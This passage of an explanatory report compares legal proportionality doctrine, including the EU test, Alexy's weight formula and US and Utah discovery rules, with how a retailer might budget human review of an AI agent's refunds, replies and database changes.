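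To use a fixed budget well, the team ranks the work by benefit per minute of review and starts from the top, continuing until time runs out. No other plan avoids more expected loss, because a minute moved to work lower on the list would avoid less. This assumes that each review takes a set time and that reviewers stay equally alert all day.

Suppose a second retailer has 600 minutes of reviewer time a day and the following work:

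| Class | Items a day | Error rate (*p*) | Loss per error (*L*) | Chance of catching it (*d*) | Minutes per item (*t*) | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: replies | 1,000 | 2% | $20 | 0.8 | 1 | $0.32 |
| B: refunds | 200 | 5% | $400 | 0.7 | 3 | $4.67 |
| C: database changes | 20 | 1% | $200,000 | 0.6 | 15 | $80.00 |

Reviewing everything would take 1,900 minutes. The database changes come first and use 300 minutes. The other 300 minutes cover half of the refunds, and nobody reads the replies. The reviews of database changes avoid $24,000 of expected loss a day and the reviews of refunds avoid $1,400, for a total of $25,400. Other plans do much worse:

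| How the team spends 600 minutes | Errors caught per day, on average | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All database changes and half of the refunds | 3.6 | $25,400 |
| 200 minutes on each class | 5.6 | $17,000 |
| The same share of every class, about 32% | 7.3 | $8,560 |
| Replies only | 9.6 | $192 |

The plans that catch more errors avoid less loss, so a manager who judged reviewers by the number of mistakes they found would push them towards the worst plan. *Accuracy in Adjudication* (Kaplow, 1998) makes the underlying point about courts, where the benefits of greater accuracy vary greatly by context. The best plan may also be hard to keep up, because reviewers doing its most valuable work would usually find nothing. On these figures, they would catch a bad database change about once every eight days.

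AI oversight researchers have reached similar rules. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) considers an agent that works in stages, only some of which a person can review. The best schedule minimises the remaining loss plus the cost of the reviews, which is the same sum Posner uses. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends spending review time where it improves quality most, and compares this to how engineers divide a transmitter's power among channels according to how much each can gain.

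### The price of a minute

The last work to fit into the budget sets the price of a reviewer's minute, which here is $4.67, the benefit of another minute spent on refunds. Work arrives throughout the day, so reviewers cannot sort it all in advance, but they can compare the benefit per minute of checking each unusual item with that price. Suppose the agent proposes a bulk refund of $5,000 that would take ten minutes to check. If *p* and *d* are the same as for other refunds, the check avoids an expected loss of $17.50 a minute, which is more than $4.67, so it should go ahead.

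The price also shows whether the budget is large enough. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, or $0.67 a minute, the retailer should pay for another 300 minutes a day to check the remaining refunds, which would cost $200 and avoid $1,400 in losses. It should stop there, at 900 minutes a day, because reading replies avoids only $0.32 in losses a minute.

Shorter checks may prevent more loss with the same amount of reviewer time. Suppose a one-minute check of a refund catches 40% of the errors and a three-minute check catches 70%. The first minute is then worth $8, and each of the next two is worth $3. After the database changes, the team could give all 200 refunds a one-minute check and use the last 100 minutes to finish checking 50 of them. It would avoid $1,900 of loss on refunds instead of $1,400.

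The retailer can also calculate what a guarantee of fairness would cost. Suppose 20 of the refunds come from customers who write in Spanish, and the agent gets 14% of these wrong, nearly three times the usual error rate. If these refunds average only $40 each, checking them avoids $1.31 of expected loss per minute of review, so under the ranking nobody would check any of them. Checking all 20 would take an hour away from other refunds and increase the retailer's total expected loss by about $200 a day, and people would have to decide whether treating these customers equally is worth that amount.

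Some guarantees may pay for themselves. For example, the retailer could promise that a person will review any refusal a customer contests. Judging by the Social Security figures, contested decisions are wrong more often than others. If 10% of contested refusals were wrong, reviewing them would prevent $9.33 in losses per minute of review, twice the benefit of checking refunds at random. But the promise would not help customers who don't contest their refusals.

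### When the estimates are wrong

The retailer's figures for *p* and *L* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A database change might have a loss of $20,000 instead of $200,000 because the backups work better than anyone expected. The ranking can survive one such mistake, because database changes are worth 17 times as much per minute as refunds, and refunds are worth 15 times as much as replies. Two mistakes together can reverse it:

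| What is actually true | Replies | Refunds | Database changes | Review first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimates are right | $0.32 | $4.67 | $80.00 | Database changes |
| A bad database change costs $20,000 | $0.32 | $4.67 | $8.00 | Database changes |
| Only 0.5% of refunds are wrong | $0.32 | $0.47 | $80.00 | Database changes |
| A bad database change costs $20,000, and only 0.1% are bad | $0.32 | $4.67 | $0.80 | Refunds |
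| A bad database change costs $20,000, and 50% of refunds are wrong | $0.32 | $46.67 | $8.00 | Refunds |

In the last case, the team should spend the whole day on refunds, which would avoid $28,000 of loss, compared with $16,400 under the original plan. An agent that misreads a new returns policy could reach an error rate of 50% in a day.

A single mistake can lead to the wrong budget even if the order stays the same. If only 0.5% of refunds are wrong, checking them prevents $28 in losses an hour, which is less than the reviewer costs, so the retailer would be paying for checks it should drop.

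For this reason, the first estimates need only be good enough to put the classes in order, and the team can improve them as it works. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tests a method in which each human check helps to correct the AI's predictions and also shows how much another check on that task would help. The method uses optimistic estimates of that benefit for tasks with little data, so they get some checks before it settles on priorities. In simulations, it needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an even spread of checks to reach the same accuracy, but on a real survey with 68 tasks the reduction was at most 4.5%. The method is designed to make estimates accurate rather than to minimize loss, but the modest result on real data is still a reason not to expect much from fine-tuning the allocation. Most of the gain in the retailer's example comes from the huge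 differences in stakes. The team also needs to reserve some checks for randomly chosen replies, or it will have no reliable error rate for the replies it never reads.

The team can measure *d* by inserting known-bad outputs into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Reid and colleagues recommend. If they catch 28 of 40 planted refund errors, *d* is about 0.7. For many actions by AI agents, though, people may not agree on what counts as an error. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), human reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately.

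### When reviewers get tired

The calculations so far treat *d* as fixed, but tired reviewers miss more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions to hold for human approval. One passes five actions a day to a person and the other passes five hundred. The second can be more dangerous if the reviewer becomes too tired to notice the few actions that matter. The paper derives this result from a model of fatigue and does not test it on people.

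In the retailer's case, slight fatigue is enough to make extra review harmful. Suppose the retailer pays for overtime so that the same people can also read all 1,000 replies, which avoids $320 of loss a day. The database changes carry $40,000 of expected loss a day, so each percentage point of detection there avoids $400. If the extra reading lowers detection on database changes from 60% to 59.2%, a decline the team would probably never notice, it cancels the entire benefit.

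If fatigue lowers *d* by the same proportion for every class, the ranking does not change, although each review prevents less loss. Even if fatigue affected only database changes, *d* would have to fall from 0.6 to below 0.035 before refunds moved ahead of them. The timing of each review matters more. Suppose *d* halves after the first 300 minutes. The team then avoids $24,700 of loss if it reviews database changes before refunds, but $13,400 in the opposite order. Agents may propose database changes at any hour, so the retailer could hold the non-urgent ones until the next morning, or keep one reviewer off refunds to handle the urgent ones.

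## What does the European proportionality test require, and how has it entered AI law?

Under the European proportionality test, a court asks whether a measure's benefits outweigh its burdens, as in a cost-benefit analysis, and also whether a less burdensome measure would work as well. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) traces the test to nineteenth-century German law. After the Second World War it spread across Europe and later to countries such as Canada and South Africa. Judges mostly use it to decide whether a government may restrict a constitutional right for a public aim. In EU law it also limits what regulators may demand of companies, including AI developers.

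### The three steps

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, set out the EU version of the test, which has three requirements:

- **Suitability:** the measure must serve a legitimate aim, consistently and with at least a minimum of success.
- **Necessity:** no less restrictive measure may be equally effective.
- **Balancing:** the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

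Suppose a regulator orders the online retailer from the opening example to have two people approve every output of its AI agent. The retailer's team would need 5,800 minutes a day but has 1,080.

The order is suitable if a second approval stops some harmful errors. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of destructive database changes will together catch 84% if their mistakes are unrelated. If both run the same generic check, the second adds nothing. A team with five times more work than it can do may also start approving outputs without reading them. But the suitability test is easy to meet, so a judge would probably find the order suitable.

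To challenge the need for a second reviewer, the retailer would have to find a less burdensome check that works equally well. A single approval does not qualify if it catches fewer errors. Software that compares each refund with the order record might qualify if it catches as many wrong refunds as a second person would. The team could also test each database change on a copy of the database first. If that exposed every fault a second reviewer would find, the second review would be unnecessary.

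Suppose no alternative works as well as two approvals, so the order reaches the balancing step. On the earlier figures, errors in replies cause an average loss of half a minute per reply. Two people would together spend 4,000 minutes a day reading the 2,000 replies to prevent at most 1,000 minutes of loss, which is a clear imbalance. Each database change carries an expected loss of two hours. One half-hour review avoids 72 minutes of that loss, and a second avoids another 29.

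A strict cost-benefit rule would reject the second review of a database change, which takes 30 minutes and saves 29. A European court would probably accept it, because the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. Courts also leave regulators some discretion when the assessment is complex and depends on technical evidence. The regulator could therefore defend two-person approval for database changes, but not for routine replies.

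### Alexy's weight formula

Balancing is the most disputed step. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that judges have no rational standards for it and so weigh "arbitrarily or unreflectively". The German legal theorist Robert Alexy answered with a formula. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, starts from the rule that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Judges grade the harm on each side as light, moderate or serious, and Alexy gives these grades the values 1, 2 and 4. In its simplest form, the formula is

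weight of the right = harm done by interfering ÷ harm done by not interfering.

If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is proportionate. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which balancing cannot resolve.

Alexy's example is a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on health warnings for tobacco products. The court considered the duty to print the warnings a minor interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their profession, and the health risks of smoking were serious. The weight of the producers' freedom was therefore 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, and the warnings were clearly proportionate. Alexy would grade a total ban on tobacco as a serious interference. Weighed against the same health risks, that gives 4 ÷ 4, a stalemate.

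The full formula adds two more quantities on each side:

weight of the right = (*I₁* × *W₁* × *R₁*) ÷ (*I₂* × *W₂* × *R₂*).

The number 1 marks the restricted right, and 2 marks the competing aim. *I* is the harm, *W* is the importance of the principle in general, and *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions. Alexy sets *R* at 1 for reliable assumptions, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for those that are merely not evidently false.

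He uses this version to work out what the same court must have assumed when it upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The judges accepted that the legislature's assumptions about the need for a ban were only plausible, so protecting public health scored at most 4 × ½, or 2, even if the danger was serious and the two principles were equally important in general. A serious interference with liberty would have scored 4, and the court would have struck down the ban. The court must therefore have treated the interference as moderate at most.

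The reliability term gives the retailer a reason to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Requiring two people to approve ten database changes a day might be a light burden that prevents a serious harm, for a score of 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. If the only support for the second reviewer is an assumption that nobody has disproved, the score rises to 1 ÷ (4 × ¼) = 1, a stalemate.

Critics reply that the numbers only make a judgement look more rigorous. The legal scholar Niels Petersen makes a version of this objection, which Borowski answers in *On Apples and Oranges*. Light, moderate and serious form a ranking, which does not measure how much worse a serious harm is than a moderate one. Multiplying and dividing the grades requires that information, so an arbitrary choice of numbers can decide the case. In the cannabis ruling, for example, if the grades were worth 1, 2 and 3, a moderate interference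 would score 2 ÷ (3 × ½), or 1.33, and the ban would be unconstitutional on the same judgements.

Borowski responds that a ranking is enough, because a court needs to know only which side weighs more. He and Alexy regard the numbers as an illustration. For them, the formula matters because it identifies the judgements a court has to justify. Borowski also thinks it naive to expect balancing to produce one correct answer in every case, and argues only that it does so in some.

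This reply works for the simple formula, because any rising set of numbers gives the same winner. It works less well for the full formula, where someone must decide how much doubt about the facts should reduce the weight of a serious harm. Alexy doubles the value at each grade because he thinks the protection of a right should grow faster than the severity of the interference, but tripling would also achieve that. A team that borrows the formula for AI oversight would be wise to record the grades and the evidence for them, and to distrust any decision that depends on the exact score.

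### Does the test constrain the people who apply it?

When legal experts apply the test, their judgments depend on both the facts and their own politics. For *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, 331 Israeli legal experts each read one of 16 versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists. They were 20 percentage points more likely to find the plan proportional if it was meant to prevent an attack rather than punish one, and 24 points more likely if the strike was away from a built-up area and so endangered fewer bystanders. The estimated chance of approval was 91% among political hawks and 52% among doves.

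The experts answered a separate question about each step of the test, and fewer plans passed when they had to satisfy every step. But the full test did not reduce the influence of politics compared with balancing alone. The researchers also found no evidence that the experts' judgments depended on how severe an attack the plan would prevent. That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes the test will match a measure to the stakes, although it comes from hypothetical cases on one highly charged subject.

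Experts also disagree widely about amounts. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) summarises a study in which specialists in the ethics and law of war, and military officers, stated how many civilian deaths they would accept in an attack on an enemy headquarters. The specialists' median answer was 125, and the middle half of their answers spanned 450. The officers' median was 50, and the middle half of their answers spanned 183. Both groups accepted more deaths for a more valuable target. Managers setting review tiers might similarly agree that database changes deserve more attention than replies, yet differ several times over on how much.

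Which step of the test people apply also affects the outcome. *Necessity or balancing* (Steiner, Netzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) compared versions of the test. In one experiment, described by the Israel Democracy Institute, 322 practising lawyers and law students considered a proposal to limit suspects' rights to protect public safety. Those who asked whether a milder measure would work rejected the proposal more often than those who weighed its benefits against its harm.

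The most reassuring evidence comes from *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, in which van Aaken and Sarel (2022) gave administrative judges and students the same kinds of cases in different wording. The wording had very little effect on the judges' proportionality rulings, although the judges were still susceptible to other biases in unrelated decisions. This result does not contradict the Israeli one, because resisting a change of wording may be easier than setting aside one's own political views.

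In practice, courts often do not follow the steps in strict order. The Israel Democracy Institute's project compared rulings from Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Poland and South Africa. Judges in several of these countries left steps undecided or continued after a measure had failed one. They often drew on flaws from earlier steps when they reached the final balancing. German judges relied almost entirely on balancing, the step that gives them the most freedom.

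### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies proportionality directly to human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider, which develops the system, can build oversight measures into it or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much.

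Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from their faces at a distance. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This amounts to a review rate of 100%, but only for identifications that lead to an action or decision.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second reviewer where a mistake would do the most harm. A legislature that uses the exception is weighing the burden on the authorities against the risk to people who could be misidentified.

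Judges have also accepted human review as a remedy for unreliable software. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the digital rights group EDRi, describes a ruling on the automated screening of passenger records. The court allowed the screening to continue with manual review, even though five out of six people the software flagged were falsely identified. EDRi argues that this error rate alone should have made the screening unsuitable. Under the ruling, travellers depend on the manual reviewers, who would have to clear five people for every one they confirm.

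Apart from the rule on biometric identification, Article 14 does not specify how many outputs a deployer must check. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mainly by their use, and does not rank individual outputs. An employer's recruitment system is high-risk whether an output rejects a strong applicant or merely changes the order of two people who will both get interviews. The retailer's agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class, because customer service is not one of the listed uses. Article 14 would then not apply even when the agent proposes to delete a database.

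In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues criticised this approach when the Act was still a draft. They argued that fixed categories based on broad areas of application could make the rules too strict for some systems and too lax for others. They proposed assessing each system in realistic scenarios that take account of the source of danger, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and what safeguards exist. Alexy's formula would then help check whether the legal burden suited the scenario. This method would distinguish between two uses of the same recruitment system, but an employer would still have to decide which of the system's outputs to review.

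Article 14 does not yet bind anyone, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates

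According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market before the December 2027 date comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Setting burden against information

Since August 2025, a different part of the Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate whether those models pose systemic risks. EU regulators must act proportionately when they decide which evaluations to require. In an article in *Science*, Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, considered how to make that decision.

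They would measure an evaluation's effectiveness by how much it reveals about a risk. A good evaluation reflects real conditions, detects meaningful changes in the model's performance, relates closely to the harm in question and uses sound measurement methods. Its burden includes the resources needed to develop and run it, such as computing power and staff time. It also includes intrusion, such as when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt its use.

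The three legal steps can be shown on a graph of effectiveness against burden. A suitable evaluation meets a minimum level of effectiveness. A necessary one lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is at least as informative and less burdensome. Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier. The choice should reflect the latest estimate of the model's risk and the provider's capacity, and how far the provider has caused its own difficulties. US judges similarly disregard costs that a party has brought on itself.

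Mougan and colleagues apply this to the risk that criminals will use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and compare three tests. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model strong hints, including the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails despite this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but passing the test is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most varied flaws and appears to cost the most.

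All three tests can be necessary, because each reaches some level of effectiveness with less burden than the other two. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require a more demanding test only if signs of higher risk appeared. Mougan and colleagues add that EU law requires precaution, which is a strong reason to keep testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate.

The article describes the burdens and benefits of the three tests in words, without numbers. According to the article, researchers still need ways to set the minimum level of effectiveness and to decide when two evaluations are equally effective. An evaluation can be better in one respect and worse in another, so the position of the frontier depends partly on judgement.

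### What the necessity step adds

The same graph can compare ways of reviewing AI outputs. The table uses the detection rates from *Counting the Bandages*, at three minutes per lookup. It also includes an invented option in which a second reviewer repeats the first reviewer's lookup and catches the same defects.

| Check on one draft | Minutes | Defects caught | Passes the necessity step? |
|---|---|---|---|
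| One lookup | 3 | 32% | Yes |
| The same lookup by two reviewers | 6 | 32% | No, one reviewer does as well |
| Three lookups | 9 | 48% | Yes |
| Nine lookups | 27 | 100% | Yes |

A cost-benefit analysis could justify the wasteful option. If a missed defect causes a loss of ten hours and 5% of drafts are defective, the two reviewers spend six minutes to save almost ten, so using them is justified if the only alternative considered is no review. An analyst who compared every option would notice the waste, but people often assess only the proposal in front of them. The necessity step requires them to look for alternatives.

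It also does not require quantifying the harm. The repeated lookup is wasteful whether a missed defect causes a loss of ten minutes or ten thousand hours. This is useful for harms such as humiliation or discrimination, and for teams whose estimates of loss are unreliable.

But the necessity step cannot determine how many outputs to check. If the retailer's team reads 360 replies a day instead of 180, it catches more errors but spends twice as much time. Neither plan achieves the other's result with less effort, so both are necessary in the legal sense. The same is true of every sampling rate, as long as reading more replies catches more errors. Balancing excludes only the rates whose burden clearly outweighs their benefit, and reasonable people may disagree about which those are. To choose among the remaining rates, the team still needs a limit on its time, a judgment about how much time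 catching an error is worth, or a target for how accurately to estimate the error rate.

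## Do proportionality rules change what happens in court?

The European test excludes wasteful checks but doesn't determine how much checking to do. US courts have tried two ways of deciding how much discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, to allow. Under the federal balancing rule, a judge weighs six factors in each dispute. Since 2011, Utah has sorted cases into three tiers, mostly by the amount of money claimed, and set limits on discovery for each tier. Researchers disagree about whether the 2015 change to the federal rule had much effect. After Utah's reform, some kinds of case settled more often and all kinds ended sooner, but the state changed so much at once that nobody can say how much the tiers contributed.

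### Was discovery out of proportion before 2015?

A rule against disproportionate discovery can help only where discovery would otherwise be disproportionate. *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) examined whether discovery was disproportionate, for the committee that drafts the federal rules. Lee and Willging, who worked at the federal courts' research agency, the Federal Judicial Center, surveyed lawyers in civil cases that had ended in the last three months of 2008. About 47% replied. Most of the questions concerned one particular case, so the lawyers had to describe what had happened instead of giving a general opinion of litigation.

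In the median case, discovery, including fees, cost 1.6% of the stakes according to plaintiffs' lawyers and 3.3% according to defendants' lawyers. More than half of the lawyers thought the cost was right for their client's stakes, and more than 60% thought discovery had produced the right amount of information. Most also reported that the two sides had reduced the burden by cooperating. Judges had largely neglected proportionality since 1983, but lawyers still seem to have kept costs in line with the stakes in the typical case.

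These lawyers were judging work they had charged for, and nobody asked the clients who paid for it. The median also doesn't show how expensive some cases are. Defendants' total litigation costs ranged from $5,000 at the 10th percentile to $300,000 at the 95th. A rule that restrained only the most excessive requests could do a lot of good without changing the typical case.

The survey also could not settle how much discovery should cost relative to the stakes. *Producing Procedural Inequality Through the Empirical Turn* argues that lawyers and scholars have turned to data partly to avoid political questions, such as who should have access to courts and information, and that their debates remain as polarised as ever.

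### Did the 2015 amendment make a difference?

Lawyers on both sides expected the amendment to have a large effect. Plaintiffs' lawyers feared losing access to evidence they needed, and defense lawyers looked forward to lower costs. Klonoff (2018), in *Application of the New "Proportionality" Discovery Rule in Class Actions*, tested these predictions on class actions, which involve some of the broadest requests for evidence. He read every published decision on a request to compel discovery in these cases between December 2015 and April 2018, about 135 in all.

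Klonoff found little change, as the article's subtitle, *Much Ado About Nothing*, suggests. Judges still cited decisions from before the amendment and examined each request in detail. They were especially generous with evidence about whether people could sue together as a class. He thought almost every dispute would have ended the same way under the old rule.

That conclusion depends on his judgment of what the old rule would have produced. He had also served on the committee that drafted the amendment, although he wrote the article in a personal capacity. He calls the study anecdotal and notes that published decisions cannot show whether plaintiffs are suing less often, asking for less evidence, or giving up more in negotiations before a judge gets involved.

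The last two could hide a large effect. Suppose plaintiffs used to ask for ten years of emails, and judges granted half of the disputed requests. After the amendment, plaintiffs ask for five years and judges still grant half. Someone who counts rulings will find no change, although plaintiffs now receive half as much evidence. A team overseeing an AI agent would have the same problem if it judged a new review policy only by how often managers overruled the reviewers.

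In *Mountain or Molehill?*, Baicker-McKee (2017) examined early data on the amendment's use and reached a very different conclusion. He reports a "staggering change" in how often parties and courts used proportionality to narrow or reject requests, though he could not tell whether it would last. The two findings may be compatible. Judges may have started to use the word "proportionality" for decisions they would previously have explained in another way. Class actions may also be unusual, because the claims of thousands of people can justify a very expensive search.

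Ten years after the amendment, some defense lawyers still complain that judges neglect it. Clements (2025), in *10 Years After the Rule Changes on Proportionality*, writes that many courts do not analyse the six factors thoroughly. His firm represents companies that want less discovery, so his claim is weak evidence about courts in general. If he is right, one possible reason is that judges depend on what lawyers tell them. Zambrano (2018), in *Judicial Mistakes in Discovery*, used the rule changes to explore whether mistakes in lawyers' briefs lead judges to apply outdated law.

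Larger datasets have not resolved the disagreement. Court dockets cover far more disputes than published opinions do, but many federal courts and individual judges have added their own discovery requirements and keep changing them. A shift in the numbers after 2015 could come from these local changes rather than from that year's amendments to the federal rules.

The critics may also have influenced the result. In *The Politics of Proportionality in State Civil Rulemaking*, Pettit-Toledo thinks that some early predictions of harm were overstated, but suggests that the warnings may have made some federal judges more cautious. Her survey of all fifty states shows that some adopted the federal standard and others did not, and that Hawaii's supreme court expressly rejected it. Researchers could compare trends in these states, although states that choose to change their rules probably differ from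 the rest in other ways too.

### Utah's three tiers

Utah's courts had modelled their discovery rules on the federal ones. By 2011, the state's own rules committee had come to regard this as a mistake, because the federal rules suited complex cases with large sums at stake and most of Utah's cases were neither. Many people could not afford to use the courts. From November 2011, the size of the claim determined how much discovery each side could have:

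| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed | $50,000 or less | More than $50,000 but less than $300,000 | $300,000 or more |
| Written questions to the other side | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests to admit a fact | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests for documents | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Hours of questioning witnesses under oath | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Days to finish gathering facts | 120 | 180 | 210 |

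Cases that do not claim a sum of money, such as divorces, go into Tier 2. The witness hours in the table exclude experts, who have separate rules. If the worker in the age-discrimination case claims $40,000, she can make five requests for documents and question the company's managers for three hours, but she cannot send written questions. If she claims $60,000, she can make ten requests for documents, question the managers for fifteen hours and send ten written questions.

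A party that needs more discovery than its tier allows can ask the judge or reach an agreement with the other side. Either way, it must certify to the court that the extra discovery is proportional and that the client has approved a budget. Utah therefore kept a balancing rule for exceptions and used the tiers to set discovery limits for ordinary cases in advance.

The reform also required each side to disclose, without waiting for a request, the documents and witnesses it might use at trial. A party that failed to disclose something in time could not use it as evidence. The party asking for discovery now had to show that its request was relevant and proportional, and a judge could make that party pay some or all of the cost.

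### What happened after the reform

The National Center for State Courts evaluated the reform with partial funding from the US Department of Justice. It compared 52,649 cases filed in the first half of 2011 with 47,513 filed in the first half of 2012, and followed both groups through June 2014. The earlier cases had no tiers, so the evaluators used the amount claimed to assign each one to a tier. They also surveyed lawyers and held focus groups with 15 judges.

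Defendants had formally answered the claim in only 18% of the earlier cases and 16% of the later ones. Discovery rarely takes place without an answer, so the evaluators concentrated on the cases with one, called contested cases here. The settlement figures below cover the contested cases that had ended by June 2014. The other columns give the share of all contested cases still open 540 days (about 18 months) after filing, calculated from the evaluators' counts.

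| Type of case | Settled, before | Settled, after | Open at 18 months, before | Open at 18 months, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, debt collection | 18% | 19% | 12% | 5% |
| Tier 1, other | 30% | 43% | 30% | 16% |
| Tier 2, family | Under 1% | Under 1% | 24% | 16% |
| Tier 2, other | 33% | 49% | 34% | 23% |
| Tier 3 | 38% | 56% | 60% | 36% |

Settlement rates rose by 13 to 18 percentage points in three of the five groups. Those groups contained only about one in seven of the later cases, because debt collection and family cases dominate the Utah courts. Cases of every type ended sooner.

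The effect on discovery disputes was mixed. Outside debt collection, the share of Tier 1 cases with a dispute fell from 6.2% to 1.7%, and in Tier 3 it fell from 18.3% to 10.9%, although the Tier 3 result was only marginally significant. In Tier 1 debt collection, the share rose from 2.2% to 5.6%. The National Center for State Courts suggests this increase may be good news, because people who owe money may now be asking collection agencies for proof. Its less encouraging explanation is that the agencies' lawyers had started to file the same motion routinely.

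The reform did not increase the number of lawsuits, although the evaluators had expected cheaper discovery to encourage people with small claims to sue. They could not establish whether the reform reduced costs, because they had no cost figures from before it. In each tier, fewer than 20% of the lawyers who responded to a survey agreed that the new limits had lowered the cost of discovery in their case, and more than 40% disagreed. But only about 19% of those who received the survey responded, and the evaluators suspected that critics were more likely to respond.

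Nobody measured whether the outcomes became more accurate. The evaluators inferred from the settlements that both sides had enough information to negotiate well and that both accepted the results as fair. But a plaintiff who cannot get the evidence she needs may also settle, for less than her claim is worth. This gap is serious for AI oversight because faster review is useful only if the reviewers still catch the errors that matter.

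### Why the tiers may not deserve the credit

Automatic disclosure began on the same day as the tiers and could have increased settlements on its own. When both sides see each other's main evidence early, they can estimate who would win and agree on a settlement amount. The evaluators give much of the credit to disclosure. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the two periods, so it cannot separate the effect of the tiers' limits on requests from the effect of automatic disclosure.

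Utah's courts were changing in other ways too. They introduced a faster procedure for discovery disputes, with filings limited to four pages per side and a hearing by telephone. They reorganised staff into teams that supported judges and managed cases, and in April 2013 they began requiring lawyers to file electronically. The recession that began in 2007 had also brought a surge of debt and foreclosure cases, and its effects may have been fading.

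Several of the results do not fit the idea that limits on discovery caused the improvement:

- Settlements also rose in cases without an answer, where there was normally no discovery to limit. In Tier 2, excluding family cases, they rose from 7% to 15%. The National Center for State Courts suggests that lawyers may have settled early because they knew the limits would apply, but this could also be a sign that something else was encouraging settlement.
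- Debt collection cases ended sooner, although they involve very little discovery. Lawyers estimated a median of four hours per case, and the evaluators expected a successful rule to have no appreciable effect on them.
- In the Tier 2 cases outside family law, outcomes in 2008 looked more like those after the reform than those just before it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have been a return to normal after an unusual year.

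The mix of cases also changed. Contested injury and other tort claims increased from 116 to 435, or from 17% to 47% of contested cases outside debt collection and family law. Lawyers in a separate survey estimated that 81% of car accident claims settle, compared with 55% of business disputes. If those estimates are roughly right, the settlement rate would have risen even if lawyers had handled each type of case as before.

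One comparison does favour the reform. Judges in three of Utah's eight districts had traditionally managed cases more actively, and their cases already ended sooner. After November 2011, cases sped up by a similar amount in those districts and in the rest of the state, so the improvement did not come only from some judges becoming more active. Other changes that affected the whole state could still explain it.

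Utah could have isolated the effect of the tiers by introducing them in some districts a year before the others, or by introducing automatic disclosure first. Plaintiffs choose how much to claim, so cases just above and just below a threshold such as $50,000 may differ in more than the rule that applies to them. Comparing those cases, as researchers sometimes do with thresholds, would therefore not work well here.

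### Did lawyers keep to the limits?

In the survey, lawyers generally reported staying within the limits on questions, requests and witness hours in more than 90% of cases. The National Center for State Courts reports that the two sides filed an agreement for extra discovery in 0.9% of cases, though its detailed table lists 99 agreements, or 1.4%. One side made a contested request for extra discovery in 0.4% of cases. Agreements were much more common in Tier 3, with 35 in 220 cases. Judges issued 64 orders on these agreements and requests, only four of which denied extra discovery.

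There are two explanations for so few requests, and both may be true. One is that the limits were generous enough. In about a third of Tier 1 and Tier 2 cases, neither side used formal discovery beyond the automatic disclosures. The evaluators wondered whether the limits were too loose. They suggested that, if a planned trial of closer case management succeeded, Utah might apply the Tier 1 limits to larger cases by default and let the judge and lawyers adjust them at an early meeting.

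The other explanation is that lawyers arranged extra discovery among themselves without telling the court. Judges in the focus groups widely suspected this. The survey could not settle the question because the lawyers' memories were unreliable. They reported filing agreements for extra discovery in 26 cases, but court records confirmed only ten. The records also showed agreements in 21 other cases that the lawyers had not mentioned.

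Lawyers took the deadlines much less seriously. When discovery is complete, they are supposed to file a certificate that the case is ready for trial. Of 1,543 cases that should have had one, only 91 did, and about half of those certificates were on time. Of the cases without a certificate, 40% stayed open more than six months after it was due. Some lawyers telephoned the court to arrange the next step instead, so a missing certificate does not prove that discovery was late. But the survey also suggests widespread delay. Among cases that had completed discovery or gone to a decision, lawyers reported finishing fact-gathering on time in 38% of those in Tier 1 and 25% of those in Tier 2. In Tier 3, they reported no case that met the deadline.

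The difference may depend on who enforces each limit. A lawyer who receives a sixth request in a Tier 1 case has good reason to object. When both sides are busy, neither has much reason to complain about a missed deadline, so the court has to notice it. Utah's software could check whether cases were keeping to the timetable, but most judges in the focus groups did not know this and had not asked their staff to check.

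### Tier inflation

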